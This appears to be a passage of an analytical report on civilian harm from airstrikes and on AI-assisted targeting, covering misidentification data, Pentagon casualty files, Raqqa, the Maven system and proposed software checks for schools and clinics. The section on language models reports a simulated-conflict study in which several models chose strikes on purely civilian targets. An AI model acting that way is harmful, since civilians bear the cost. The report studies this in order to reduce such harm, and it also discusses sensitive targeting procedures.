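If those figures are right, lawyers and journalists who focus on how commanders weigh civilian lives against military advantage are looking at the rarest cause. But McNeal doesn't explain in his summaries of the paper where the percentages come from or how many strikes they cover, and he qualifies them with "assuming my statistics and description are accurate". The figures are a useful rough guide from around 2010, but they are too uncertain to use as a forecast for another war.

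Part of the reason misidentification accounts for 70 percent of harmful strikes may be that estimating distances and blast prevents many of the others, so the figure doesn't show that the estimates are a waste of time. Suppose that without any estimates, 500 of the 10,000 strikes would have hurt people near a correctly identified target, and that the estimates prevent all but eight of these. If the staff stopped making estimates, misidentification would fall from 70 percent of harmful strikes to about 12 percent, but only because many more bystanders were being hit.

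The estimates can't correct a mistaken identification. McNeal gives the example of a building with three rooms. Planners believe that fighters are in Room 1 and civilians are in Room 2. They choose a smaller bomb and set it off in the far corner of Room 1, which should leave everyone in Room 2 unharmed. If the fighters have moved to Room 3 and the civilians to Room 1, the same plan misses the fighters and kills the civilians, and a more accurate bomb makes those deaths more likely.

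Larry Lewis of CNA (2018) found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers in an area with daily attacks mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA's share is lower than McNeal's, but both may be right because CNA used a wider set of incidents, while McNeal's figure covers only planned airstrikes that followed the method.

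People made these mistakes while looking at the target and deciding whether to shoot, so CNA concluded that human control of weapons must involve more than requiring a human decision at that moment. It recommends several layers of protection before and around that decision, including better targeting practice, policy and testing.

### The Pentagon's own files

The largest public collection of cases comes from The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files*. In March 2017, the newspaper requested the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, and it later sued to get them. It received more than 1,300 reports, totaling over 5,400 pages, on airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Its reporters then visited more than 100 sites where strikes had reportedly harmed civilians and interviewed survivors, according to New America's *The Civilian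 Casualty Files* (2021).

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes failures that included flawed intelligence and faulty targeting. In one case, US forces mistook a car for one carrying a bomb and destroyed it as Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children were fleeing the fighting in it. The strike killed the family and three other civilians (The Press Democrat, *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*).

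In another case, observers in Ramadi in November 2015 saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State fighting position. A military review later concluded that the object was a child, who died when US forces struck the building. This error differs somewhat from the one with the car, because the building may really have been a fighting position and a check of the target alone could have passed. The observers failed to recognise that a civilian was being taken inside.

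The files also include mistakes about whole groups of buildings. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 19 July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. They reported killing 85 fighters, which would normally count as evidence that the checks had worked. But they had hit houses, according to the Times article reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

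These files are good evidence of how strikes go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate because they cover only strikes that somebody reported for harming civilians. They omit thousands of others, both those that harmed no civilians and those whose victims had nobody to report the harm.

To estimate how often airstrikes killed civilians, Khan and a sociologist had earlier investigated 103 strikes in one area of northern Iraq, interviewing witnesses and officers. One strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The official rate was therefore about one strike in 155, or 0.6 percent, which is close to McNeal's figure of less than 1 percent for an earlier period.

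This survey is the most direct test of the official rate, because the researchers looked at strikes whether or not anyone had complained. It covered only 103 strikes, so the true rate for similar strikes could plausibly be from about 13 to 28 percent. Even the low end is about 20 times the official rate. But one area of Iraq may not represent the whole war, and the survey doesn't establish which check failed in each case.

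The undercount also makes the breakdown of causes less reliable. Investigators can classify only the incidents they know about, and the military tends to miss deaths inside buildings. Many of those deaths probably happen because the military failed to detect civilians in or beside a genuine target. If so, the official records understate the share of harm caused by failures to detect civilians and overstate the share caused by misidentification.

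### Tighter rules in Afghanistan

The best evidence that restrictions can help comes from Afghanistan. A special operations task force noticed that civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft bombed compounds (walled groups of homes) to support troops on the ground. Its commander limited when aircraft could attack compounds, and McNeal writes that the number of incidents "dramatically declined". NATO's command in Afghanistan later extended the restriction to all its forces.

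From June 2009 at the latest, all airstrikes in Afghanistan had to be planned in advance unless troops needed emergency support or a pilot was acting in self-defence. By 2010, if staff expected a planned strike there to cause even one civilian casualty, the Secretary of Defense or someone higher had to approve it. Some reports suggested that the head of Central Command later received this power.

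The task force accepted that its crews couldn't reliably tell who was inside a compound, so its rule stopped them from bombing compounds in many of the situations where a mistake was likely. The rule didn't require anyone to get better at recognising civilians. A targeting cell that uses software could likewise refuse to attack types of object that its model or databases often get wrong.

McNeal gives no numbers for the decline and no comparison with units that kept the old rule, so it's hard to tell how much of the decline the rule caused. The fighting may have moved elsewhere, or an unusually bad period may have ended by itself. But poor counting alone is unlikely to explain the decline, because many troops on the ground in Afghanistan could see the results of a strike.

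Commanders worry that restrictions like these protect the enemy or endanger their own troops. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) concludes from two decades of operations that US forces found ways to reduce the civilian toll while remaining effective, but applied them inconsistently. How much a force can reduce the toll and remain effective probably depends on the situation, since a patrol pinned down by gunfire from a compound has fewer alternatives than an aircraft watching the compound from above.

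### Following the rules in Raqqa

In Raqqa, the coalition caused hundreds of civilian deaths while mostly following its procedures. US aircraft and artillery supported the local ground forces that drove Islamic State out of the city in 2017. RAND studied the battle at the Pentagon's request and found that the department had "abided by its policies and procedures". RAND blamed the deaths and injuries mainly on poor intelligence and the circumstances of the battle, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

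Some of the decisions that mattered most came before staff checked any target. Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties* reports RAND's conclusion that surrounding the city probably increased civilian harm. Checking individual buildings couldn't give trapped families a way out. Relying on air power also put civilians at greater risk, while reducing the danger to American troops.

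There were also too few drones, and the same ones had to find targets, follow friendly troops, support soldiers under fire and assess damage afterwards. McNerney and colleagues write that in cities like Mosul and Raqqa, militaries may not be able to spend days watching one place to learn who uses it. One senior officer told them that understanding where Raqqa's civilians were would have required more human intelligence.

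What happened in Raqqa suggests that following the procedure is not enough. If the intelligence is poor, staff can complete every step and still not know that a family is in the basement. This doesn't prove that the checks were useless, because nobody knows how many people would have died without them.

### Why the same mistakes come back

A military could improve its analysts' casualty estimates by comparing them with the number of casualties that actually occurred. The first step is to assess collateral damage after a strike, which the Joint Chiefs' rules made optional until 2019 but now require. But McNerney and colleagues found that intelligence staff usually focused on whether the attack had achieved its military purpose, then moved on to the next target unless somebody reported civilian harm.

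The Pentagon sees no need for such statistics and says it already updates the method with data from weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. But data on where a bomb landed can correct only the blast radius, not an estimate of five people in a house where 20 were sleeping.

Commanders would also have a purely military reason to want the comparison. According to an argument quoted in Defense Daily, a review might find situations in which the method overestimates civilian casualties, and correcting this would let commanders carry out strikes they now refuse. They could also correct any underestimates it found.

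Investigations into individual strikes often don't help other units. They vary widely in how much detail they record, which McNerney and colleagues point out that reviews in 2010 and 2018 had already criticized. Because an investigation suggests wrongdoing, the military limits who can read it. Even the people involved in a strike often didn't see the findings, so a crew that mistook a farmer for a fighter could go through an investigation and learn nothing from it.

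Staff also tended to treat each investigation as a separate event. The Times reports that military officials admitted they had not analysed their casualty assessments together to look for patterns before the newspaper did. In *Civilian Casualties*, an article reposted by Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, Michael McNerney of RAND says the department had "exactly zero permanent staff" whose only priority was preparing the military to reduce civilian harm.

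The Pentagon created such posts later in 2022, but in 2025 it cut most of them and the funding for a database that could have allowed some of these comparisons.

McNerney and colleagues also worried about larger wars. They found that the US commands for Europe and the Pacific, which were preparing for war with Russia and China, had no final procedures for assessing civilian casualties. Some staff at these commands doubted that lessons from Iraq and Afghanistan would apply. Their doubts were reasonable, since nobody could investigate every strike in a war with thousands a day. But the military could still estimate the total harm and study a random sample of strikes, much as Khan did with 103.

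### Strikes before and after AI

Nearly all these figures describe strikes in which people found the targets. McNeal and CNA used evidence from Afghanistan that predates Project Maven, and the battle for Raqqa ended in October 2017, about two months before the US military first took Maven's models to Somalia. The Times files stop in January 2018. These sources therefore can't establish whether AI makes strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians.

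The counts for Syria in 2019 do overlap with the use of Maven. That year, the software detected a vehicle near Barisha, and a strike killed two of the three men in it. The US military rejected the survivor's claim, so its total of 21 presumably leaves out those two deaths. If the military uses such counts to evaluate an AI system, the system's record will look better than it is.

In 2026 Shabibi reported that civilian deaths rose when the US military began to use AI. The rise is worth investigating, but it isn't enough to blame the software, because the rules of engagement, the pace of the war and the number of strikes on cities may all have changed at the same time. Researchers would need to know which strikes began with a machine's detection and which with a person's, then compare similar targets, including those that staff rejected.

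Some of the older findings should still apply, because a camera can't see through a roof, whether a person or an AI system flagged the building.

The biggest change may be the number of strikes. If 1 percent of strikes harm civilians, a force that makes 100 strikes a day will average one harmful strike a day, and a force that makes 1,000 will average ten. To average one as well, the second force would have to cut that rate to 0.1 percent. A faster campaign might also end the war sooner, which could save civilians, but commanders can't count on that when they approve the first day's targets.

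## Using software to check for civilians and protected sites

Software could also search for reasons not to strike, which would help a force that has many more targets to check but few extra analysts. It could compare each proposed target with other evidence and hold any case with conflicting evidence until a person resolves it.

The college that moved into a former brigade headquarters still has a military code in its record, which nobody has checked since 2019. A program could flag the record for its age alone. It could also look up the coordinates on a public map, find a college there, and search a recent satellite image for things a headquarters seldom has, such as a playground. The program would only have to detect that two sources disagree, not decide what the building is.

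### Comparing maps, pictures and live video

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that after the Minab strike, some targeting experts hoped for software that would automatically compare targets with services like Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. The school hit in the strike would have been easy to find, since it had its own website, as Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports, and appeared in Iranian business listings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) argues that commanders must use information from all available sources, and that in cities this should include the internet.

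Palantir sells a tool called Collateral Concern Check, which searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The search always covers the no-strike list, and the user can add other data, such as phone locations or recent photos from aid groups. A related program uses AI to look for civilians in reports, videos and social media posts, and a user confirms or rejects each finding.

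The user also chooses the radius and the number of checks. With a radius of 150 metres, the clinic 200 metres from the launcher would not trigger an alert, so hurried staff could reduce their workload by choosing a smaller radius.

The fullest set of proposals comes from Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, who drew on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents. They suggest software that would:

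- watch the area around a target for people who arrive late, because drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings;
- compare the picture behind a harm estimate with a newer one, and point out changes such as extra cars beside a house;
- warn that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following;
- recognise protective symbols such as the red cross.

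A program comparing the military's image of the Minab school with a picture from 2026 might have found little change, because the military's image reportedly dated from about 2019, when the building was already a school. To detect the conversion, the program would have needed an image from before it, or a way to compare the new picture with the written record of a military facility.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers look over targets in the last day or two before a strike and, by common practice, request a computer comparison of satellite images if they notice an anomaly. But a reviewer who believes an old description of a target has little reason to request one. If the comparison were run on every fixed target, it would not depend on a reviewer noticing an anomaly.

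Lewis and Ilachinski also consider the 2021 Kabul strike. They suggest that an alert about people near the car could have triggered an automatic pause, but the software would have had to spot, within two minutes, the one visible child, whom everybody watching had missed. Their other idea, checking the car's stops against a list of aid offices, seems more promising. The US military counted visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence of a threat, but had no matching process for counting visits to humanitarian sites as evidence of innocence. The car had stopped at an aid organisation's office, and a program with such a list could have flagged that stop hours before the launch.

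### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of adjustments to Maven, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source data on civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

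A source told Bloomberg that Palantir's new tools look for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for errors that human reviewers may have missed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Before the war, some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to do something close to this.

These changes address the right problem but don't fix its source, because Maven can't correct the military's master databases. If it flags a supposed barracks as a school, staff can drop the target, but the old record will stay in the database until the responsible agency changes it. Until then, another command could select the same building as a target.

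Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that wrong or outdated intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake, The Yeshiva World reports. Nobody has published how many targets the new checks have flagged, how many of those flags were correct, or how often commanders went ahead despite them.

It is also unclear how much of this is new. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that such platforms already include functions to flag the age of data and prompt further verification. If Maven had such a function in February, either nobody had set it up properly or its warnings didn't reach the people who needed them, and another alert could fail for the same reason.

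### Gaps and false labels on public maps

Checking a target against a public map can catch an error only if the map includes the school or clinic. The clearest counts of mapped sites come from Africa, where several countries are at war, and they show large gaps in the maps.

OpenStreetMap is a free map that volunteers edit. *Mapping physical access to healthcare for older adults in sub-Saharan Africa* found 24,571 health facilities on it, compared with 98,745 public ones in an inventory built mainly from official lists. The map therefore included at most a quarter of the inventory's facilities. These figures date from around 2020, and volunteers have presumably added many clinics since.

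Schools may be no better mapped. *A spatially-explicit harmonized global dataset of critical infrastructure* extracted 863,928 education facilities from OpenStreetMap, about 74.5 percent of them schools, or roughly 644,000 schools worldwide. *OpenHamoye* (2026), a mapping project, uses a dataset with 204,513 schools in Nigeria alone. That is nearly a third of the worldwide figure, far above Nigeria's actual share of the world's schools, so the volunteers' map must have been missing a great many.

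A list may also give the wrong location for a site or include one that no longer exists. *Spatial accessibility to basic public health services in South Sudan* started from a database of 1,877 health facilities. About 400 had no satellite-based position, so the researchers took their coordinates from place names and online maps. A point in the middle of a village could easily be more than 200 metres from the clinic. The researchers also had to remove facilities that war had closed or destroyed.

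One remedy is to combine sources. *The effect of conflict on damage to medical facilities in Mariupol, Ukraine* cross-referenced four public databases. But some databases copy from each other. OpenStreetMap exchanges data with Healthsites, a separate project that maps health facilities, so when a clinic appears in both, the two listings may come from one volunteer's entry.

People can falsify public maps too. In 2026 somebody renamed a school in Kirkuk, Iraq, "Iranian Consulate" on Google Maps, and frightened parents rushed to collect their children, according to Shafaq News' *When maps lie*. A student reportedly renamed another school "American Military Base" as a prank. Experts told Shafaq News that armies don't choose targets from such labels. An armed group could also label its weapons store a school.

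The safest rule is to let public maps stop a strike but never support one. If a site is labelled a school, an analyst has to check it. If it is labelled a military base, or has no label, the analyst learns nothing about whether an attack is lawful. Under this rule, the prank in Kirkuk would do no harm, and a militia's false school label would cause the attacker some delay. Some errors would still go uncaught because of gaps in the map, but staff would have no reason to assume that an unlabelled site is safe to attack.

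Even an incomplete map can help identify protected sites. An airstrike in Shiraz, Iran, hit an emergency medical base and killed 20 people. New Lines Magazine found that Google Maps showed an emergency doctor's office beside the point of impact, and that a user had marked something at the site on OpenStreetMap about seven years earlier.

### Judging what a building is for

When the map doesn't label a building, the program has to rely on imagery. No one appears to have published a measurement of how accurately Maven, or any other model, can tell from imagery whether a building is a school, a clinic or a barracks. Maven's published figures, such as the 60 percent from 2024, are for recognising objects. They don't show how well it can identify a building's use, because a lorry has a typical shape, while a clinic may look exactly like the house next door. A program could reliably recognise schools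 with painted playgrounds but often miss classrooms above a shop.

Public tests of language models on related tasks are also scarce. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared 46 models with human experts on 150 synthetic interviews about people's needs in crises. The models varied in how well they recognised worries about physical safety and needs that people expressed indirectly. This matters if software reads aid workers' reports for signs of civilians. For example, a careful reader would infer from "the families in the classrooms need blankets" that the school is full at night, even though there is no reference to danger or a target.

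*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three models as decision-makers in a 14-turn simulated conflict. On average, LLaMA-3.1 chose 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o chose 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These numbers are weak evidence about Maven today, because developers have since released much stronger models and choosing a strike is a different task from checking one. But the nearly fourfold difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is a good reason to test the specific model that will do the checking.

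### Painted emblems and the digital emblem

Red crosses and red crescents are easier to recognise because the symbols are standard. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes a pass-or-fail test in which a targeting program must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. It says the Pentagon has no specific requirement of this kind. It also says that models may treat emblems as background because their training data comes mostly from combat. An aid convoy can resemble a military one, with armoured vehicles driving in a column and plenty of radio traffic.

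Australia's armed forces have shown in field experiments that emblem recognition can be useful, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. A fair test would have to include faded paint and infrared images, in which coloured symbols are hard to distinguish. An emblem may be false, or a hospital may have lost its protection, so an alert should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic ruling. The emblem is reserved for medical services and the Red Cross movement, so an ordinary school like the one in Minab wouldn't display it.

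The Red Cross is also developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable marker for the servers, networks and websites of medical services and Red Cross organisations. Somebody about to attack a computer system could see from the marker that the law protects it. The emblem doesn't locate buildings, so it would not have helped the aircrew in Kunduz or an analyst measuring the distance to a clinic. It also can't keep out an attacker who ignores it.

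### When a second check adds little

Suppose 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a check by people misses 10 percent of them, or 100. A software check also misses 10 percent. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the people's, it will miss 10 of those 100:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent

But if both checks read the same wrong database, the software may miss all 100, and the two together still miss 10 percent. Most real pairs of checks probably fall somewhere between:

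| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Wrong targets that pass both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent checks) | 10 of 1,000 |
| 50% (some shared evidence) | 50 of 1,000 |
| 100% (same wrong database) | 100 of 1,000 |

A poor but independent source can therefore be more useful than a good one that isn't independent. A public map that contained only 40 percent of the relevant schools and clinics would catch 40 of the 100 errors that got past the analysts, while a flawless program that reread the faulty database would catch none.

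Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related objection that AI can amplify and institutionalise existing failures. Central Command's new open-source data should help, as long as the software treats a discrepancy with the official record as a reason to stop instead of discarding it as noise.

### What staff do with the alerts

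Supporters of these checks can argue that they save analysts time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and software catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the 990 sound targets, or about 50. At half an hour per alert, 20 analysts could resolve the roughly 59 alerts in about an hour and a half. Giving all 1,000 targets the same attention would take them 25 hours. Software also applies the same comparison to every target and doesn't get tired. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) calls this kind of use a "gut check" that could flag anomalies and oversights in human decisions.

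David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, likes such tools but doubts they would matter in a war with China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there could be tens of thousands of targets a day, and that many, such as an invasion fleet or a buried command post, would have no civilians nearby. He may be right about the fleet, but a force with that many targets would also need automatic checks more for the rest.

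In the same example, about 50 of the 59 alerts are false, so people might start ignoring them. Commanders in the Iran war reportedly overrode warnings about old records. An automatic hold is harder to ignore because the target can't go forward until somebody releases it, but a hurried officer will do that if it takes only one click. A stricter version would require new evidence, such as a picture from that week, and the name of the person who accepted it. Troops under fire would need an exception, as they have under the existing rules.

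Targets without an alert may be a bigger problem. Suppose analysts working alone would catch seven of the 10 wrong targets, and the software, using a patchy map, would catch five. If the analysts keep working as before and the two checks are independent, one or two errors should get through. If the analysts rely on the software and stop checking, five will get through, compared with three if they had no software. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that AI meant to support decisions can degrade the judgement that legal compliance depends on. A screen that reads "no conflict found in two databases, newest picture 80 days old" would be less misleading than a green tick.

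The Pentagon could also use such software to justify employing fewer people. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) alleges in its headline that it is already doing so. The staff cuts are well documented, but they began before Minab and the new checks came after it, so the Pentagon can hardly have made the cuts because these tools were ready. Advisers also do different work from the software, which can compare a thousand records overnight but can't phone an aid group to ask whether a clinic has moved.

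*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes a rule for when the checks fail. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the system in comparable missions until independent reviewers had examined the data and the approvals. It would also have to explain the software's role publicly. The rule is modeled on software engineering teams that stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. A suspension would give the Pentagon a strong reason to finish its inquiries quickly. But suspending all of Maven would also switch off its new protective checks, and staff would go back to using the same old database by hand. A better rule might suspend attacks only on the kind of target involved, such as fixed sites with old records, and leave the checks running.
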